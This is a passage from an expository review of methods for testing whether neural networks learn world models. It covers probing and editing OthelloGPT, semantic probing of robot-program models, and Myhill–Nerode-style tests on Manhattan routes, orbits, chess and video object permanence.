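which comes to 45 per cent for the multilayer probe. Garg trained on fewer positions than the original researchers did. With their best error rate of 1.7 per cent, the same formula would give more than 90 per cent. Either way the multilayer probe's answers reflect some flips, but the score can't show whether the network or the probe worked them out.

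### Editing the board

To find out, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the board that the probe detected and let the network continue. For each test, they picked a square and a new colour for its disc, then adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated this at each later layer because the network tended to undo the change. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, presumably from the earlier moves, whose activations the researchers had not changed.

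If the network merely stored moves and the probe computed the board from them, we would not expect an edit that changes the probe's output to make the network predict moves that are legal on the new board. The researchers therefore counted the legal moves on the new board, took that number of the network's top predictions and compared the two lists. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, one for the illegal move on the network's list and one for the legal move missing from it.

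Over 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position. The unedited network's predictions, scored against the same new boards, averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These unreachable boards strengthen the result because the edit can't have worked by replacing one stored legal game with another. The procedure was designed only to change the probe's output, not to produce particular moves, so the moves were a separate check.

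### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

Because linear probes had done so badly, Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best linear probe for black and white got 75.0 per cent of squares right, while the best one for mine and yours got 99.6 per cent.

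The two sets of labels contain almost the same information, but "black" depends on a combination of facts, like the two switches in the previous section. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. If the activations encode "mine" as a high value along some direction, that value indicates black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe has to give the value the same weight every time, but a multilayer probe can take the turn into account.

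Changing the labels after the failure changed the claim about the format in which the network represents the board. The earlier claim, that a linear probe can read black and white from this network, still counts as failed, so this was not the kind of rescue that Popper warned about. The claim that the network represents the board in some form had not failed, since the multilayer probe and the edits both supported it.

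A researcher who could relabel the board in any way could probably find a version that suits a linear probe. Nanda and colleagues made only a small change, a rule that swaps two labels depending on whose turn it is and is the same for all 64 squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this rule also suits the task, because a player can work out the legal moves by knowing which discs are their own. That study reports accuracies almost identical to those of Nanda and colleagues, from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last.

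A high score on new labels still needs a comparison. Nanda and colleagues list accuracies of 34 to 37 per cent for an untrained network, but these are hard to interpret because a probe would get 53 per cent by calling every square empty. Garg's comparison is more useful. The record of moves gives 81 per cent on the new labels, and the linear probe gets 98.6 per cent, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the record's score and a perfect one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that Nanda and colleagues "resolved" the worry that the probe had computed the board. The probe's linearity doesn't settle this by itself, since a linear program gets 80 per cent from the record, but the record can't explain the probe's accuracy above that score.

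Nanda and colleagues also repeated the editing experiment, a test the new labels could have failed. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. If the probe could read this direction but the model didn't use it, the model's moves should have stayed the same or become disordered, with an average of about 2.7 errors or more. The average was 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which the earlier experiment hadn't tried. This left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

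The first experiment searched for a suitable edit in each position, whereas this one reused the same few directions, so its edits were less likely to work by luck. The prediction was not especially risky, because the earlier edits had already shown that something in the activations controlled the moves, and the researchers could choose how strong to make the new edits. But it was a new test of the new claim, like making new films after revising a hypothesis about the cups. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) recreates the linear probes and also reports near-perfect edits.

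Another edit worked less well. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The network's moves evidently depend on this direction too, but the edit does not fully produce the intended board.

### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) restates a common account of the network, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that to predict legal moves. If so, the board representation should be complete at an earlier layer than the move predictions. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer from which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first from which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, increasingly so towards the end of the game.

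Requiring all 64 squares is strict, since a single irrelevant square can make the board seem to be computed late, but relaxing the requirement gave similar results. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet when they edited the network's board representation in 1,000 endgames, it made an average of only 0.112 errors, measured against the edited board. The representation therefore affects the moves even in endgames, where the network often seems able to find them without it.

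Other evidence suggests that the network has many small rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one procedure that it applies along every line. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes how earlier researchers found a neuron that becomes active after a trapping move and changes the trapped discs in the board representation. Another group described each neuron by a logical condition on the contents of squares, and found that neurons for trapping patterns were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. In this form, the claim that the network uses a set of heuristics is testable, because a neuron with a stated condition should respond to new boards that meet the condition and not to others.

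If the network computes the board using local rules, those rules are compatible with the claim that it represents the board. A pupil who multiplies by combining memorised facts still has the product on the rough paper. However, rules that bypass the board limit the claim that the network uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this, and treat an approximate fit to their definition as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

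Local rules also give a reason to doubt how general the representation is, because the network could make mistakes on patterns that no rule covers. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01 per cent, which counts only the top prediction. Missing rules could explain the increase, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

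### What an edit leaves open

An edit can also change a network's output in just the way a researcher predicted without affecting what the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how with a very small network. In a version with numbers, the network has three units:

- A copies the input, but no later step uses it.
- B is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it were not.
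- C copies the input, and the output includes its value.

An input of 3 therefore gives the activations 3, 0 and 3 and an output of 3, and an input of 5 gives 5, 0 and 5 and an output of 5. A researcher runs the network on 3 and tries to make it behave as if the input were 5 by editing the activations along a direction that changes A and B equally. A differs by 2 between the two inputs and B differs by 0, so the edit adds the average difference, 1, to each. The activations become 4, 1 and 3, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

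The edit has used the information in A to activate B, a dormant pathway that plays no part when the network runs normally. C, which normally determines the output, has not changed, so the researcher only seems to have found where the network represents its input.

One control repeats the edit without its disconnected part, A. B is 0 for both inputs, so there is nothing to add and the output stays at 3. Another control replaces A and B completely with their values for an input of 5. This also leaves the output at 3. The edit to a single direction therefore had a larger effect than replacing everything in that part of the network, which is a warning sign.

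*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites such a case from a language model that had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. An edit along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but replacing all of the component's activations increased it by 8 per cent. This warning sign isn't proof, however, because in the same experiments a direction that the researchers had validated by other means also had a larger effect than replacing all the activations at that point. Some researchers reply that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

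Checking that the edited activations look normal is not enough to avoid the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit produce activations outside the network's usual range. This can be harmless, if the network's behaviour does not depend on the unusual part, or it can activate hidden pathways. But *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an edit no larger than the natural difference between two inputs can also activate a dormant pathway, as the edit to A and B did.

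Both Othello experiments compared the edited network with an unedited one, which doesn't control for the strength of the edit. The precision of the results partly makes up for this. If a position has 10 legal moves and the edit should replace one of them with one of 20 other empty squares, there are 200 possible exchanges, so an edit that merely disrupted the network would rarely produce the right one. It is harder to rule out that the edit activated a dormant pathway that happened to produce legal moves.

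Researchers could push the activations equally far in a random direction, which should not produce the new legal moves. They could change a disc that affects no legal move, which should leave the predictions unchanged. They could also replace the activations with those from a real game whose board differs only in the chosen square. This last control is impossible for the unreachable boards, which are the best evidence against a stored game but also where an edit is most likely to create activations that never occur in normal use.

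### Changing what the instructions mean

A different experiment leaves the activations alone and changes the answers the probe has to learn. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each program lists instructions to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Ahead of each program, the model received five examples of a grid before and after the program ran, but never the grids in between. On new examples, it wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

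Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict where the robot was after each instruction, which way it faced and whether it faced an obstacle. The rival explanation is that the activations contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and that the probe learns to carry out those instructions.

A probe might predict the robot's state from activations that contain only a list of the program's instructions, by learning to carry them out itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, ran the same programs again under those meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations contain only a list, a probe should learn to carry it out equally well under either meaning. If they represent the robot's actual state, the states under the original meaning should be easier to predict. Random labels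 can't distinguish these cases because they don't follow from the instructions step by step, so a probe would fail even with a perfect list.

One alternative swapped left and right turns. The other gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move", for example, and "pick up a marker" meant "turn right". Each score below is for the robot's current state and is the geometric mean of the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles.

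| Probe | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probe for the original meaning scores highest in every row, and Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis that the activations hold only a list. But the probes for the altered meanings also do well. With two hidden layers, swapping left and right lowers the score by only 1.7 points. The raw score of 82.3 per cent is therefore very little evidence of how much the model contributed. The small difference doesn't show that the model contributed little, because a strong probe may be able to convert the original state into its mirror image.

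Jin and Rinard also point to a period early in training when the probes scored well although the model's programs were highly repetitive. About a fifth of the way through training, for example, the model always wrote nine instructions to pick up a marker. The original meaning lost its advantage over the left-right swap in this period, and they take this as evidence that the method corrects for what the probe learns. For the nine-marker program, however, there could be no advantage, because a program with no turns means the same thing after the swap and so the two probes had identical labels.

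The comparison has two more serious flaws, which the same researchers later identified. The marker instructions don't affect the robot's position or direction under the original meaning, but they make it turn when all five meanings change. The altered states may therefore be harder to work out, in which case the probe would do better with the original meaning even if the activations held only a list. The model had also received the final grid, which results from the original meaning, so a probe could use it as a clue to the original states but not to the altered ones.

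### Isolating the effect of training

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out what a fair comparison requires. The rules of the robot's world can affect a probe's score in three ways: through the text on which the language model trains, through the labels on which the probe trains, and through the labels on which researchers score the probe. Only the first concerns what the model has learned. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy if rules A produced the model's training text and rules B produced the probe's labels. With M for the original rules and M′ for the altered ones, the quantity of interest is

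effect of training = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring it directly means training a second language model in a world with altered rules, which is too expensive for large models. Retraining only the probe gives a different quantity, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). Jin and Rinard prove that if this difference is positive, so is the effect of training, as long as the altered rules meet two conditions:

1. acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)
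2. acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The second condition is enough to prove the result for the original rules. If acc(M′, M) is no higher than acc(M, M′), subtracting acc(M′, M) from acc(M, M) leaves at least as much as subtracting acc(M, M′) does. For example, if a probe scores 51 per cent on the original meaning and 36 per cent on the altered one, at least 15 points come from what the model learned. The first condition makes the same conclusion hold when the two sets of rules are exchanged, and it rules out altered rules that are simply harder.

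In their new experiment, Jin and Rinard kept the marker instructions the same and rotated the meanings of the other three, so that "turn right" meant "turn left", "turn left" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn right". They used randomly chosen programs and replaced the final grid with a copy of the starting one, which removed the clue. They also separated the states after 6 to 10 instructions, the only ones that had appeared in training as final grids, from earlier and later states.

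| States | Original meaning | Advantage over altered meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Encountered as final grids | about 48% and 51% | about 12 and 15 points |
| Not encountered | about 52% and 58% | about 4 and 7 points |

Each cell gives figures for probes with one and two hidden layers. The states with the higher raw scores show the smaller advantage, perhaps because many of them come after only a few instructions and a probe can easily learn to compute them. A researcher who looked only at raw accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which states the model represents better.

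Jin and Rinard argue that the altered rules meet both conditions by symmetry, since they only rename instructions. The symmetry is exact when two instructions swap meanings. But their main experiment rotates the meanings of three, and a rotation of three isn't its own reverse, so renaming alone doesn't guarantee the second condition there. However, they also tried swapping only "move" and "turn left", and the results were nearly identical.

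The method only works where different rules would have produced different text. A researcher can write down such rules for a robot, but it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The method also tests only whether the model learned the property, so showing that the model uses the robot's position would still require editing the model's internals.

When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the advantage was about zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of labels, and say that a negative result with one valid alternative is no evidence against their hypothesis, while a single positive result is enough to accept it. The proof does support conclusions only from positive results, and a probe that can easily convert a path into its mirror image would hide a real effect. But the 2023 experiment found a small advantage with the same swap, before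 the researchers removed the clue from the final grid. That clue may have produced some of the earlier advantage, although the researchers also changed which programs they used and how they trained the probes.

If researchers can try any number of alternative meanings and count only the successes, the claim that the model learned the robot's state is very hard to refute. To avoid this, they could name in advance one alternative that a probe can't easily convert, such as swapping "move" and "turn left", and the smallest advantage that would count as success. An advantage near zero would then be evidence against the claim.

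## Testing world models by what they predict

A researcher can also test a learned world model without looking inside the network, by checking whether its predictions obey the rules of the world that produced its training data. The simplest version is to give the model the beginning of a game or a journey and check whether its top prediction for the next step is legal. The Othello network's top prediction is illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. How strongly such a score supports the claim that a model tracks the state depends on how well a model could score without tracking it.

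### Legal moves without a board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), give an example based on the game Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. Suppose a program picks a column at random and ignores all earlier moves. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions with no full column is

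(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal in those positions, so the program gets more than 99 per cent of positions right with no information about the board. A trained network that scored 99.5 per cent would have done little better.

In some worlds such a program can even score 100 per cent. Imagine a counter on a line of four squares. It starts on square 1 and at each step moves left, stays or moves right, without leaving the line. Staying is always legal, so a program that always predicts "stay" never makes a mistake. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained five kinds of network on lines like this, and with five squares every network's top prediction was always legal. This result isn't evidence against the null hypothesis that a network ignores the counter's position, because a network that ignored it could also get a perfect score.

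The 2024 paper proves that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence, it also gets every longer continuation right. But researchers can only test some of the sequences, and they often check only the top prediction. A model can score almost perfectly on such a test and still be far from having the right states.

### Compression and distinction

| Counter on square | Legal next moves | "Right, right" | "Left, left" |
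|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 2 | left, stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 3 | left, stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 4 | left, stay | illegal | legal |

Squares 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so a model that has confused them can still predict the next move correctly. Two moves reveal the difference, because "right, right" is legal from square 2 but runs off the line from square 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, generalizes this idea. If a world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, two states are different exactly when some continuation is legal from one and not from the other. In the tall Connect 4 grid, that continuation may be hundreds of moves long.

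Vafa and colleagues turn the theorem into two tests. The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. For example, "right" and "right, right, left" both put the counter on square 2, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. The score is the share of pairs for which the researchers find no continuation that the model allows after one history but not the other.

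The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, such as "right" and "right, right". It produces two scores:

- Recall is the share of continuations that really distinguish the two states, such as "right, right", that the model also allows after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of continuations the model treats differently in this way that really do distinguish the states.

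Both tests are necessary. A program that always allows every move gets a perfect compression score, because it never treats two histories differently, but its recall is zero. A program that treats every history as a separate state can have perfect recall but fails the compression test.

### Streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and one from random routes. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection from their activations in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

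The researchers ran the same tests on two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on tournament games and one on random games. They also introduced detours, replacing some of each network's steps with randomly chosen legal ones, and checked whether the complete route or game was still legal.

| Training data | Legal, no detours | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal, 1% detours | Legal, 10% detours |
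|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Routes under varying traffic | 96% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello tournaments | 100% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The last row shows the network whose board representation researchers probed and edited in the previous section. Its high scores show that a network trained only on sequences can pass these tests, so the failures in the other rows are informative.

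Part of the contrast with next-step accuracy comes from the choice of histories. The next-step test used routes like those in training. The compression and distinction tests used random walks through the map, leaving out any step to which the network gave a probability below 0.01. Such walks are rare in training data made up of shortest routes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on random routes scored only 0.50 on compression.

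That score also depends on the threshold for counting a move as allowed. A network gives every move some probability, so the researchers counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 0.01. In a smaller run with a threshold of 0.0001, the random-route network's compression score rose from 0.46 to 0.79, while its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. With a threshold of 0.000001, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. None of the thresholds they tried produced high scores on every measure, but the size of the failure varied a lot with the threshold.

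A network might also have the right map but make occasional random errors. To test this, Vafa and colleagues used a program to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-route network's journeys. The result contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. They then took correct journeys, added random errors at the network's error rate and drew a map from those journeys. This second map was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the network's map.

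The researchers did not run a similar control for their test of language models, which used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but its compression score was only 0.21. In each case, the researchers tried five further statements after two equivalent sets of clues, and a single disagreement counted as failure. A model that always worked out the right arrangements but made a random error in one judgement in ten would give matching answers to a statement with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and to all five with probability 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37. Seven of the eight language models scored below that, but one of the seven reached 0.35, which is hard to distinguish from the score of this hypothetical model.

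### The inductive bias probe

A model that represents the state in a general way should also rely on it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples leave several ways open. For the line of squares, the method works like this:

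1. Give each square the label 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each one according to the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it further so that it predicts the labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The researchers count how often two sequences get the same prediction across the 100 copies. They don't score accuracy because the examples may not determine the right label for a state. "Right" and "right, right, left" end on the same square, so they should always get the same label. "Right" and "right, right" should get different labels about half the time. From these counts the researchers calculate a same-state score and a different-state score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

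| Network | Five squares, same-state | Five squares, different-state | Othello, same-state | Othello, different-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Most language models are transformers. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. In Othello, the untrained transformer did about as well as the trained one on pairs with the same board and better on pairs with different boards, which would suggest that training gave the transformer no tendency to generalise by board. But when the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to identify which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Training had evidently produced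 something that the probe did not detect and that helped with a new task about the board.

Vafa and colleagues say that models with better probe scores do better on three such tasks, and report correlations of up to 0.97 without giving their signs. They summarise the probe as R/(1 − D), where R is the same-state score and D is the different-state score. The rounded figures in their tables give correlations of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 between this summary and accuracy, so better probe scores went with worse performance. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this negative relationship, but the tables still don't support the claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

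The study also tests a rival explanation, that the networks group states by their legal next moves, much like a model that confuses squares 2 and 3. If so, they should treat two different boards more alike when the boards allow the same moves. The trained transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line of squares.

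### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from a law that also applies to other problems:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

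They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. They then applied the inductive bias probe, using labels calculated from the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned copies of the model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

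In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a positive control, they gave the true state to a simple predictor that copies from the most similar examples. The same search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

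The network may have lacked necessary information, but this is unlikely to explain the whole failure. A light planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so its positions provide almost no information about m₁. To reduce this problem, the researchers included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's mass does affect the motion. That network's formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which rises with mass and falls with distance but is not an inverse-square law.

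The positive control doesn't show that fine-tuning would preserve a Newtonian representation in a network that had one, because the simple predictor received the true state directly and needed no fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can overwrite what a network has already learned. They repeated the orbital experiment with a network of the same size and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which is trained on the network's activations and leaves the network unchanged. They tested each method's force predictions on 50 sets of simulations outside the range of the training data.

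| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, activations in the deeper layers barely resembled the originals. Speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that changed most, but mass was not. The fine-tuning examples all came from a single solar system, so they included only one star mass. Internò and colleagues argue that training on such narrow data caused the network to lose what it had learned about motion. This may explain the poor predictions for our own solar system in the 2025 study. It is a weaker explanation for the five strange formulas, because those came from fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with varied masses. The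 replication also tested only fine-tuning on forces and did not repeat the comparison across 100 sets of labels.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova that none of them had learned to predict well. When linear probes on the frozen networks estimated the total internal energy, the average error was about 140 per cent for the best predictor. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18.3 per cent, presumably because the network learned the answer from the new labels. In a simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning and the frozen probe did about equally well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always distort the result, but a researcher can't tell whether it has from the fine-tuned score alone.

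The frozen probe has a rival explanation of its own. A planet's acceleration is its force divided by its mass, and for short, equal time steps it is roughly proportional to

x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)

where x(t) is the position at step t. This is a linear function of three successive positions. A network that predicts the next position well, even by fitting ellipses, may therefore contain nearly everything a linear probe needs to recover the force. To test this, researchers could give a linear probe the last two positions and the network's own prediction of the next one. If that probe also reached a correlation of 0.91, the frozen activations would be no evidence of Newton's law beyond the fact that the network predicts orbits. None of the methods in the table makes this comparison, or uses an untrained network.

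The two approaches can refute different null hypotheses. The frozen probe can refute the hypothesis that force is no easier to read linearly from the activations than from the raw input, and the gap between 0.91 and 0.45 refutes it. The frozen probe can't refute the hypothesis that the network ignores Newtonian state when it learns a new task. A high score on the inductive bias probe could, if an untrained network scored lower. A low score is ambiguous, because the network may never have represented the state, or fine-tuning may have overwritten it. Both teams' results are therefore compatible with a network in which force is decodable but not general.

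Changes to training seem to help models learn Newtonian physics. According to Internò and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu and others, 2026) reports that transformers learn it almost perfectly if they predict continuous positions, train with added noise and receive only a limited stretch of the past. Vafa and colleagues had instead divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins because this worked better than continuous values. They also cite a network from 2023 that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

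### Trying to provoke illegal chess moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) test networks against the rules of chess without setting a probability threshold or fine-tuning anything. They call a network sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample refutes soundness, so they search for counterexamples.

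Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks, one for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess programs. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black from 1,000 openings taken from its training games, while White chose legal moves in one of five ways. A game counted as a failure if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

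None of the 24 networks was sound. The table shows how often one of them failed. That network was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess to predict the next part of a move. In the last three columns, random legal openings replace the familiar ones.

| How White chooses a move | Training openings | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
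| The network's favourite | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| The network's least likely move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| To confuse a probe of the board | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| To make an illegal reply most likely | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

The same network fails in 6 per cent or 86 per cent of games, depending on the openings and White's strategy. With openings from training games, it seems much more reliable than a network trained the same way on 10 million random games, which failed 97.2 per cent of the time against the most effective strategy. Random openings remove most of that advantage. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on human games predicts good moves as well as legal ones, which keeps play close to familiar positions. Anyone who claims that such a network follows the rules therefore needs to state which positions the claim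 covers.

Soundness is a very strict standard, and the hypothesis that a network never errs is almost as easy to refute as Meehl's hypothesis of no difference. In ordinary games, 99.85 per cent of the Lichess network's moves were legal. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 10 per cent of games in which it played 70 moves, since 0.9985⁷⁰ ≈ 0.90. The differences between conditions are more informative than every network's failure.

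The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Illegal moves account for only 44.5 percentage points of the random-game network's 97.2 per cent, and the rest are wrongly predicted endings. About 70 per cent of the Lichess training games ended early, for instance because a player resigned, so when that network predicts an ending it may be imitating its training data. Two other networks were trained on games by the chess program Stockfish. Against random moves, the one that learned to predict the next part of a move failed in 14.9 per cent of games, and the one that learned to give equal probability to all the legal options failed in 91.3 per cent. Counting only illegal moves, the figures are 12.1 and 17.8 per cent. Many networks, especially those trained on all the legal options, became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data.

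Trying to confuse the board probe was the least effective strategy against the Lichess network. In about 81 per cent of the cases where it did provoke an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read. The probe therefore often had the relevant part of the board right when the network's move was illegal, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little causal influence on the moves. But their probes read only the last layer. The network could still use a representation of the board in earlier layers, which is where edits changed the Othello network's moves.

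## Whether video models keep track of hidden objects

In a board game, the rules determine the true state after every move, so researchers always know what a model should predict. Everyday scenes have no such rules, so tests of video models rely on expectations that nearly everyone shares. One is object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while hidden. A model without it could still do well on many videos by following whatever is visible.

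### From infants to IntPhys

In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen hid the box and stopped on reaching it, and in the other it swung through the full half-circle, passing through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the second event. If they had simply preferred new movements, they should have looked longer at the first, because the full swing was already familiar. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments found that infants represent hidden objects from as early as 3.5 months.

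Researchers have adapted this method, called violation of expectation, for machines. Instead of looking time, they measure surprise, which is how badly a video fits the model's predictions. *IntPhys* (2018), a widely used benchmark, tests whether models give lower plausibility scores to videos in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. Its training videos show only possible events, so a model can't learn from them what impossible videos tend to look like.

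Its successor, *IntPhys 2* (2025), explains how to balance the videos. Each scenario has two possible and two impossible versions, and what is possible in one case is impossible in another. With a ball and a screen, the four versions could be:

| Start | Screen drops, ball is there | Screen drops, no ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls behind the screen | possible | impossible |
| Nothing goes behind the screen | impossible | possible |

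A model that always assigns higher surprise to an empty ending would score 50 per cent, the same as the word-count baseline. Of the four ways to pair a possible video with an impossible one, it would get one right and one wrong, and tie on the other two.

Balancing doesn't help if the violation happens in plain view, because a model doesn't need to remember hidden objects to detect that a ball has suddenly disappeared. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that an early baseline on IntPhys had an error rate of 0.33 for visible violations of object permanence and 0.5, no better than guessing, for hidden ones.

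### The claim about V-JEPA

Meta's V-JEPA has an encoder network that turns a video into activations and a predictor network that estimates the activations for parts of the video the encoder has not received. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual activations for upcoming frames. V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs, compared with about 51 per cent for 20 untrained networks. The model scored 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks. The researchers concluded that it had acquired an understanding of intuitive physics.

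The IntPhys result clearly refutes the null hypothesis that training added nothing, but it is weaker evidence that V-JEPA keeps track of objects while they are hidden. The model did best when it received only two frames and predicted the next 14, or almost two seconds of video. A prediction made while the ball was still in view could therefore cover the moment when the ball should reappear. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle to predict the return of a red ball that appears early in the input and is then hidden, but they left this for further experiments.

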